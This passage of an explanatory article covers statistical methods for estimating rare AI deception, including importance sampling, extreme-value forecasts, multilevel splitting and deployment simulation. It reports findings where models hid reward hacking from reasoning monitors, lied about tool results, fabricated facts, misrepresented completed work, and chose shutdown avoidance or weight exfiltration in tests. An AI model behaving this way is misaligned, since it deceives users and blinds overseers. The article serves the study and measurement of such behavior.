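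These are shares of the hacks, not of all rollouts. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common over the run. If those signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as frequent per rollout. But words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement.

About 40 hacks from each end of the run would be enough to detect a change from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the change within this run is unlikely to be sampling noise. That doesn't establish that the pressure on the reasoning caused it. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there. This comparison makes the causal explanation plausible, as does the mechanism, since pressure on what a model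 writes could directly lead it to write less about its shortcuts. But Google compared only one run of each kind. Another run with the same pressure might end at 20% or 60%, so Google would need several of each kind to estimate the typical effect.

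## Estimating deception too rare to appear in a test

If a model deceives in one rollout in a million, a test of 1,000 rollouts has a 0.1% chance of catching it. But the model could still deceive often in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior would appear about 2,500 times a day.

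Counting cases is impractical when deception is very rare. By the rule of three, 1,000 rollouts with no deception rule out only rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, measuring a rate of one in a million to within 20% of its value would take about 96 million rollouts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out this problem and built the benchmark that some later studies use. They fed random text to three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a chosen token would be the most probable next one. They chose tokens whose true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they found using about 4.3 billion samples. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, a simple count is nearly always zero, whether the true probability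 is one in 10 billion or far lower.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A model with a deception rate of one in a million might always deceive in one scenario in a million and never in the others, or it might have a one-in-a-million chance of deceiving in every scenario. In the first case, a team has to find a scenario that triggers deception, and could run any other scenario a billion times without seeing any deception. In the second, the team can test any scenario but needs an enormous number of rollouts.

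Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs and ran their models at temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the input text. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare outputs by repeating the same request many times. They had five open-weight models answer each of 313 harmful requests once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' safety training.

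| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Over 10,000 answers, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help on four times as many requests as Olmo did, even though the last four models look almost equally safe when judged by their greedy answers.

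The last column depends heavily on the grader, a small language model. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the grader makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues wanted these small probabilities without the 10,000 samples. They used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events, which draws samples from a second model that misbehaves much more often and then corrects for the difference. They made this altered model by adjusting the original's internal activations. For k samples x₁ to xₖ from the altered model, the estimate is

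(1 / k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if the grader flags the sample x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly x, and q(x) is the same probability for the altered model. Both models assign a probability to every token, so software can calculate p(x) and q(x) by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in x. The sample's weight is p(x)/q(x), so if the altered model is 500,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain lie, that lie counts as 1/500,000 of a case.

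Suppose the original model deceives in one rollout in a million, the altered model deceives in half of its rollouts, and every deceptive rollout is 500,000 times as likely under the altered model. A hundred rollouts from the altered model will contain about 50 deceptive ones, each with a weight of 0.000002, and the estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 10% of the rate. Direct counting would need 100 million rollouts to be as precise.

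The ideal altered model would produce only deceptive rollouts, in the same relative proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the original model's probability of deception, so one sample would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can build that model exactly, but *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests how close sampling methods come to it. Its target behaviors are text patterns related to real problems, such as profanity or unexpected switches of language.

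In practice the savings are smaller than in the example but still useful. Angell and colleagues found that estimates from importance sampling matched direct counts from 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no cases 95% of the time.

They also tested for sycophancy and hallucination in answers to harmless questions. A sycophantic model might simply agree with a user who calls traditional working hours outdated, and a hallucinating model might describe the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. They tested two models with 20 leading questions for each trait, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which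 was rarer. These tests come closest to deception, although neither trait requires the model to know that its answer is false.

The method's estimates can be compared with direct counts only when the probability is large enough to show up in 10,000 samples. The researchers left out requests for which the direct count was zero, and even a count of 10 in 10,000 has a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which may be right but is too small for any direct count to check.

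Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about one in 8 million of helping with one request about spreading xenophobia, but an estimated 28% chance of helping with one rewording of it. If users chose among the 25 rewordings equally often, the average chance would be at least 1.1%, so the first figure would be far too low as a forecast even if it were accurate for the original wording.

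The method requires access to the model's internals, to alter the model, and to its token probabilities, to calculate the weights. A developer has both, as does anyone with an open-weight model, but a customer of a commercial service usually doesn't.

### Weights with huge variance

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the altered model rarely misbehaves in one of the ways the original does.

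For example, the original model might have two ways to deceive, stating a falsehood or leaving out a crucial fact, each with a probability of one in 2 million. The altered model states falsehoods in half of its rollouts but leaves out the fact in only one in a million. A study with 100 samples will almost always contain only falsehoods, and its estimate will be about half the true rate. About one study in 10,000 will also include an omission. That rollout has a weight of 0.5, which raises the estimate to 0.5%, or 5,000 times the true rate. The average over all studies is correct, although each study's own estimate is wrong.

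Long texts make this worse because the weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' token probabilities typically differ by 10%, up or down at random, the weights of 1,000-token texts typically vary by a factor of about 24 in either direction. For 10,000-token texts the factor is about 22,000, and one or two samples will dominate the estimate.

The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A hundred equal weights give an effective sample size of 100. If one weight is 100 times as large as each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 3.9. But this number only reflects the samples the team has seen. In the example with two ways to deceive, a study that found only falsehoods would have nearly equal weights, so its effective sample size would not be low even though it had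 missed the other way to deceive.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to control this while estimating the probabilities of much rarer events. They trained the altered model to produce the event more often, and penalized it for drifting from the original whenever the effective sample size dropped. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included.

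The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability for events rarer than one in 10 million. Yang and colleagues report this measure because the mean squared error depends mostly on a few very large errors, which may not appear in a limited number of repetitions.

They also point out that Angell's method uses examples of the unwanted behavior to build and tune the altered model. If the behavior is rare, collecting those examples can be as hard as the original problem. Their own method doesn't need such examples, but it needs some other signal to guide training toward the event.

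### Extrapolating from the worst scenarios

Importance sampling estimates the probability for one scenario at a time. Jones and colleagues instead ask how bad the worst of many future scenarios will be, given a much smaller set of tested ones. Their method starts with the elicitation probability p of each tested scenario and converts it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, and its highest values tend to follow a simple pattern. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the logarithm of the share of scenarios above a given score falls along a straight line:

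ln(share of scenarios with at least this score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The share of scenarios that score higher than the worst of n should be about 1/n, so the worst scenario's score is −(ln n + b) / a. Reversing the first formula converts that score back into a probability.

In an invented example, the top 1% of 1,000 tested scenarios have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the worst scenario has a probability of 1%. For these two probabilities, −ln p is 6.9 and 4.6 respectively, so every tenfold increase in the number of scenarios divides −ln p by 1.5.

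| Number of scenarios | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 26% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few scenarios with the highest probabilities. If the worst tested scenario had a probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, a line fitted the same way would give 4.4% for 100,000 scenarios, a third of the original forecast. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which scenarios happen to be in the test.

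Their test of misaligned actions used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions that offered two actions, one of which was to seek power, avoid a shutdown or move the model's weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose this misaligned action. The method used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

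| Average error of the forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 5 points | 12 points |
| Questions where no tested prompt passed 50% | 14 points | 18 points |

The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones. The second row matters more because it covers the cases where the test alone would have found no prompt that made the misaligned action the more likely choice. An average error of 14 points means that many of the probabilities were large, so the result is better evidence about finding a bad prompt among many than about estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million behavior.

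Forecasts of smaller probabilities were less accurate. In a test using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true worst case 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. A lie has no fixed wording, so a team would have to sample each scenario repeatedly and grade the answers. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests. Repeated sampling needs no special access to the model, but a scenario where the probability of a lie is well below 1% will usually produce no lies in 100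 answers, and the fit needs about ten scenarios with a measured rate above zero.

Other methods could estimate those smaller probabilities. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) propose precisely estimating the probability of rare outputs for a few prompts, then extrapolating to many prompts as Jones and colleagues do. In their experiment, they estimated how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read, and gave bootstrap intervals for the error. Angell and colleagues also suggest using their estimates in such forecasts.

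The main danger is that the tail may change shape beyond the tested range. Suppose one customer in 50,000 uses the model under instructions that reward lying. A sample of 1,000 customers has a 2% chance of including at least one of them. If it includes none, nothing in the ten worst scenarios will show that such customers exist. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the kinds of requests between testing and use, and they gave no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts. They checked forecasts up to about a thousand times beyond the size of the test, but a forecast for billions of conversations extrapolates much further.

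### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. If L₁, L₂ and so on are stages on the way to the event, then

P(event) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(event given the last stage)

One way to estimate the rate of a very rare event is to start with a batch of ordinary samples and keep those closest to the event. The method then copies them, varies the copies at random while keeping them at least that close, and repeats the process from the new level. The probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, so six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples at each of the six stages, the standard error would be about 23% of the rate. Direct sampling would need nearly 20 million samples for the same precision. In practice, the samples are partly copies of one another, so the saving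 is smaller.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They measured closeness as the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit of any other token. Because text can't change by small amounts, they varied the model's internal activations instead of its input. On the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods that search for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting mostly avoided this, and its estimates were closer to the true values on average, though widely scattered.

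Working with activations requires full access to the model. It also introduces a new error, because the researchers sample from a distribution fitted to real activations, and some samples may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark's true values are also uncertain at the lowest probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of nearly half the value.

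Liu and colleagues have the model start many answers at once, each with an equal share of the total weight. At regular checkpoints during the writing, they group the partial answers by how likely they seem to lead to the event, copy those in the rarer groups and drop some in the common ones. The answers left in each group share its weight, so the group's total stays the same. The estimate is the combined weight of the finished answers that show the event. It is unbiased however the researchers form the groups, because every token comes from the original model.

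They tested this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one opening about 12.4 times in a million. Each method ran 40 times with a budget of 14,336 samples. The first row below is calculated for ordinary sampling with the same budget, and the other rows are their results. Averages and standard deviations are in cases per million.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
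|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 12.4 | 29 | 84% |
| Angell's importance sampling | 16.7 | 37 | 11% |
| Splitting by toxicity score | 18.6 | 48 | 6% |
| Splitting by internal activations, then by score | 12.9 | 20 | 3% |

A method can return zero less often and still be less precise. Importance sampling usually gave a positive estimate, but a few runs were so far off that its standard deviation was higher than direct sampling's. Splitting by toxicity score did even worse, probably because it is hard to predict from a story's first words whether it will turn toxic. Only the last version beat direct sampling, needing about half as many samples for the same precision. Its typical error in a single run was still larger than the rate itself.

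Samples from splitting can also give a better estimate if the definition of the event later changes. On a different opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, which raised the true rate to 289 per million. Reusing their samples gave an estimate of 285, while reusing those from Angell's method gave 121, because the altered model was built to produce the narrower event. The same could happen with deception, whose definitions vary widely. If a team builds an altered model that tells outright lies and later decides to count misleading omissions too, its old samples will contain too few omissions.

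A version of splitting for rare inputs can work on commercial models because it needs only the prompts and the responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to search through randomly generated prompts for ones that produce extremely long answers. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. The probabilities apply to their artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

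### Overestimates and underestimates

Which estimator is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton scored their methods with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

p / e − ln(p / e) − 1

The table compares it with the squared error of the base-10 logarithm, which treats both directions alike.

| Estimate | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito loss |
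|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 1 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 4 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 4 | 94 |

A method that is 10 times too high half the time and 10 times too low the other half has a lower squared log error than one that is always 20 times too high (1.0 against 1.7). But the second method has the lower Itakura–Saito loss (2.0 against 4.1), because that loss penalizes underestimates more heavily and the second method never underestimates.

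Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal with real estimators. They compared splitting with a method from Wu and Hilton that divides each internal activation into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting had the lower squared log error on all three models, while Wu and Hilton's method did better under the Itakura–Saito loss.

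An estimate of zero makes both of these losses infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets users set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model that might deceive in dangerous ways, underestimating the risk is usually worse than overestimating it, so the developer might reasonably prefer a method that errs high. A team with hundreds of scenarios to investigate and limited time has more reason to avoid overestimates, which would lead it to investigate harmless scenarios. Both should choose the loss function before comparing methods, since that choice can determine which method scores best.

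### Applying these methods to deception

None of these studies estimates a deception rate. Most concern single tokens, text patterns, short answers or harmful requests, and researchers still measure deception by counting cases directly. In the game that Casey and colleagues used, the lowest deception rate was GPT-5.6 Terra's 6%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 17%. The highest rates were 100%, with a lower bound of 93%. These results give no information about behavior that occurs one time in a million.

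One obstacle is grader error, which doesn't arise when a program only has to check for a certain token. In the earlier example, the altered model is honest in half its rollouts, and each honest rollout has a weight of about 2 because the original model is nearly always honest. If the grader wrongly flags one honest rollout as deceptive in a sample of 100, the estimate rises by about 2 percentage points, or about 20,000 times the true rate.

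This error is easy to find. The sample contains only about 50 flagged rollouts, so people can read them all, starting with those that have the largest weights. Cases on which the readers disagree are harder. If a disputed rollout has a large weight, the estimate depends almost entirely on how they label it.

Long outputs are a second obstacle, because the weights become less stable with every token and an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool calls before it deceives anyone. Angell and colleagues give formulas for extending their method to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, but haven't tested the formulas. The weight has to include the reasoning even when the grader reads only the final answer. For conversations, the team also needs a simulated user that replies realistically.

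Splitting may suit agents better, because their tasks have natural stages. If a model in the insider-trading scenario makes the forbidden trade in one rollout in 1,000 and lies about it in 1% of those, the deception rate is one in 100,000. A test of 10,000 complete rollouts would probably contain no lie, but it would contain about ten trades. A team could save the state of the rollout after each trade and continue from there 100 times. The 1,000 continuations would contain about ten lies, enough for a rough estimate. That estimate would still be based on only ten trades, so if the chance of lying depends on how the trade came about, the uncertainty is larger than a calculation from the ten lies alone would show. The approach also fails when deception has no visible earlier stage.

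Deception is even harder to estimate when only rare inputs trigger it. Wu and Hilton mention deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while it believes it is in training. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution of inputs broad enough to include, with some small probability, anything it might meet in use. But importance sampling would still have to find an input that triggers the bad behavior, and if the trigger works like a password, no search is likely to find it. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that estimate the probability from the model's activations without finding an example, even though those methods did worse than importance sampling in their tests.

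Before relying on an estimate of one in a million, a team can test the method on scenarios in which the model deceives in about 1% of rollouts, and compare the result with a direct count. This would reveal a faulty grader or an altered model that deceives in the wrong ways. But a method that passes this check may still be inaccurate at much lower rates. Angell's method agreed well with direct counts at probabilities around one in 10,000, yet was less precise than direct sampling in Liu's story test, where the event occurred about once in 80,000 samples.

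## Measuring low rates on real conversations

Researchers design deception tests to tempt a model, so a rate from such a test is poor evidence of how often the model deceives in ordinary use. A developer can forecast the rate in ordinary use before a release by having the new model continue real conversations that users had with an older one. OpenAI tried this with its GPT-5 series and compared the forecasts with rates in real traffic after release.

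### From tempting scenarios to everyday use

Let f be the share of conversations that tempt a model in the same way as the test. Then

rate in use = f × (rate when tempted) + (1 − f) × (rate in all other conversations)

Suppose a model deceives in 20% of test rollouts. If one real conversation in 1,000 resembles the test, these add 20 cases of deception per 100,000 conversations. If only one in 100,000 does, they add 0.2. The test doesn't measure how common such conversations are or how often the model deceives in other conversations. The rate in other conversations may matter more, because a model that deceives in 0.2% of them adds about 200 cases per 100,000.

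OpenAI's figures for harmful content show that rates on test prompts can be a poor match for rates in real traffic. Its Challenging Prompts tests use real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave disallowed answers to 16.9% of the test prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real traffic, disallowed answers about sexual content were more common, at 110 per 100,000 replies compared with 14 for violence. For non-violent crime, there were no disallowed answers in the tests but 11 per 100,000 replies in real traffic.

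Scenarios designed to tempt a model to deceive are still useful for seeing how it behaves in situations that rarely arise, but they can't show how often those situations arise.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. Each shortened conversation is a scenario, and each new reply is a rollout. Because nobody has to write the scenarios, the team can use hundreds of thousands of them and run each one once, which is the most efficient design.

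An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. GPT-5 Thinking labels the replies for each tracked kind, using a fixed grader prompt for that kind. For deception and similar behavior, the grader also reads the new model's reasoning. The researchers add half a case to each count, following the Jeffreys prior, so that no forecast is exactly zero. The resulting share of flagged replies is the forecast.

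After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts. This is a stricter check than most tests of deception get, because a wrong forecast shows up within weeks.

Using the same grader for the forecast and the observed rate can hide the grader's errors. If it wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000, it adds about 100 false cases per 100,000 to both figures, so they can agree even though both are too high. A successful forecast therefore confirms how often the grader flags the model's replies, but the team still has to check separately how many of those flags are right.

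### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main study used conversations from GPT-5.2 to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in its successor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the traffic they would use to check them, which came from the second and third weeks after release. The table shows the seven kinds closest to deception, in cases per 100,000 replies.

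| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |

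Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The simulation correctly predicted that this behavior would triple, a change nobody could have predicted from the previous model's rate. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, its standard error is about 10 per 100,000, so chance alone could explain the miss of 9 per 100,000.

A model fabricates facts when it presents something as true even though its own reasoning indicates that it is not. This comes close to the strict definition of deception, which is saying something one knows to be false. The simulation predicted that the rate of fabrication would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth, to about one reply in 310.

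The worst forecast was for calculator hacking (passing off a calculation in the browser as a search), which occurred 21 times as often as predicted. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, or about three cases in roughly 200,000 replies. The Wilson interval for three cases runs from 0.5 to 4.4 per 100,000. The observed rate of 35 per 100,000 is far outside this range, so something other than a small count caused the error.

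To find the cause of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on saved conversations from its own traffic. A perfectly realistic simulation would have produced the same rates as the traffic. The rates differed, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. The change in users' conversations between the two models mattered less. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed it.

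OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The correlation between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 over 60 forecasts for three models. This measure is lenient because the behaviors range from about one case per 100,000 to several hundred, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing common behaviors from rare ones.

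A developer also wants to know whether a behavior will become more or less common. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed (McNemar's test, p = 0.06). Three of those five concern extremism, for which Challenging Prompts found no failures in any model and so predicted no direction. With deception and the other categories included, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

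### The planned comparisons and their corrections

Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered two comparisons publicly. One tested whether the simulation forecasts better than simply assuming that the previous model's rates will continue. The other tested whether it forecasts better than estimates from Challenging Prompts. For a forecast p and K flagged replies among N, the score was

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

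A lower loss is better, and the expected loss is lowest when p equals the true rate. To get a p-value, the researchers took the difference in loss between the two methods for each category. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor one as the other. The p-value is the share of all possible sign combinations that favor the simulation at least as strongly as the observed combination does.

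| Version of the analysis | p-value against previous rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts registered on April 20, with a more realistic simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis, with errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April update came after the release but before the researchers looked at the traffic for the check. They then found two mistakes. A bug had worsened the estimates from Challenging Prompts. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Since GPT-5.4's rate was 322, this error made the previous rate look like a much worse forecast than it was.

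Correcting that one number accounts for almost all of the change from 0.20 to 0.66. The loss gives more weight to common behaviors, so three of the 20 categories dominate the comparison. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking combined.

The study therefore does not support the claim that simulation predicts better overall than the previous model's rates. Simulation had the smaller error on 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed a lot, but did worse on most of those that stayed about the same. This pattern is encouraging because forecasts are most useful to developers when behavior changes, but an 8 to 3 split could easily arise by chance.

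The advantage over Challenging Prompts is also fragile. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and the p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of them favor the simulation at least as strongly as the observed one. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. The nine categories include only harmful content, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about deception.

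### The smallest rate the audit could detect

The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior above a certain rate in traffic. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten unknown behaviors and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing one or more of them, so they set the limit for each at 0.5%.

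A behavior with 20 expected cases has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The sample contained about 700,000 replies, so the threshold is

20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000

The rule of three would give a bound of only 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample. That bound applies when the behavior is known, the sample contains no cases of it, and the grader is perfect. Auditors looking for an unfamiliar behavior need several examples to recognize a pattern, so their threshold is nearly seven times as high.

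The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new behavior. The strength of this result depends on whether ten cases of a behavior are always enough for the audit to find it. If the audit detected only half of the cases and still needed ten, its detection threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. The only evidence of its sensitivity is one retrospective success. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but that behavior was fairly common.

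A rate of 2.9 per 100,000 can also mean many occurrences in a popular product. ChatGPT reportedly receives 2.5 billion messages a day. If they all resembled the sample, a behavior just below the threshold could occur about 70,000 times a day. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure rates below one in 200,000 messages for behaviors the company already tracks.

### Drift within a deployment

A model's deception rate can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for each category of behavior within a deployment, then compared successive deployments. In the median category, the rate varied more within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next. In the most variable quarter of categories, it changed more between models, so the largest jumps came with new models.

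Users may make different requests during school terms and holidays, for example, or after a news event. The researchers warn that OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the deployments. They left GPT-5.4 out of this analysis because its data covered too little time.

Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. If the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5 were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, each week would have about 14,000. A behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice in a typical week and not at all in about a quarter of the weeks. Its measured weekly rate would therefore vary widely even if its true rate stayed constant.

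The error bars in the paper's charts show one binomial standard error, which reflects only the number of replies and flags. For a rate of 200 per 100,000 measured on 700,000 replies, that is about 5 per 100,000. If the true rate also varied from week to week with a standard deviation of 20% of its average, the average over a two-week window would have a standard deviation of about 28 per 100,000, five times the binomial standard error. An error bar of 5 per 100,000 would then be much too small for a claim about the whole deployment, though it would be right for a claim about those two weeks.

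Binomial error bars also treat every reply as independent, but one person who sends the same kind of request every day can produce a cluster of similar failures, just as repeated rollouts of one scenario do. The error bars also leave out grader error and any mismatch between the simulation and the live product, and that mismatch was the main cause of the largest errors. With samples this large, these other sources of error can easily outweigh sampling noise.

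The researchers drew conversations from the whole period of the previous deployment, hoping for broad coverage. Because of the drift, they now think the most recent weeks would probably predict better.

### Replaying agents' work

An agent's next step often depends on files, websites and other services that have changed since the original conversation. A developer also can't safely give an unreleased model access to the live systems, because the model might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

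Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. They then showed another model pairs of rollouts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. That model mistook the simulated rollout for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulation had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

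This test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, misbehavior rates were close to the real ones. This is good evidence that the replays are realistic, but reproducing a model's own rates is easier than forecasting a new model's, because a new model may take different steps and use the simulated tools to access things the original session never touched.

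### Public conversations for outside researchers

Only a developer has recent conversations with its own models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the rates in OpenAI's traffic.

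The old WildChat conversations predicted current behavior better than one might expect. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI conversations. When two of these models differed, the WildChat forecasts were right about which did better in traffic 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could be far off. Across the five models, 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate.

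The method is weakest on the behaviors most relevant to deception. Sheahan and Carroll identify six behaviors most connected to agents' work, including lying about tools, calculator hacking, fabricating facts and misrepresenting completed work. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. That figure doesn't represent the size of a typical error, because it apparently comes from a different kind of average than the post's other results. Those put the mean error for all misaligned behaviors at a factor of 3.6. All six behaviors involve some form of deception, and most WildChat conversations give a model little opportunity to deceive. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

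Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the mean error for misaligned behaviors only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This larger increase is expected, because concealing uncertainty depends on what the model thought while answering.

Tests with invented scenarios may still rank models correctly, even when the rates they measure are far from those in real use. The researchers had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). But both scores cover many kinds of misbehavior, and Sheahan and Carroll point out that ordinary failures such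 as hallucination might drive both. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ widely in how often they deceive.

### Test awareness as a systematic error

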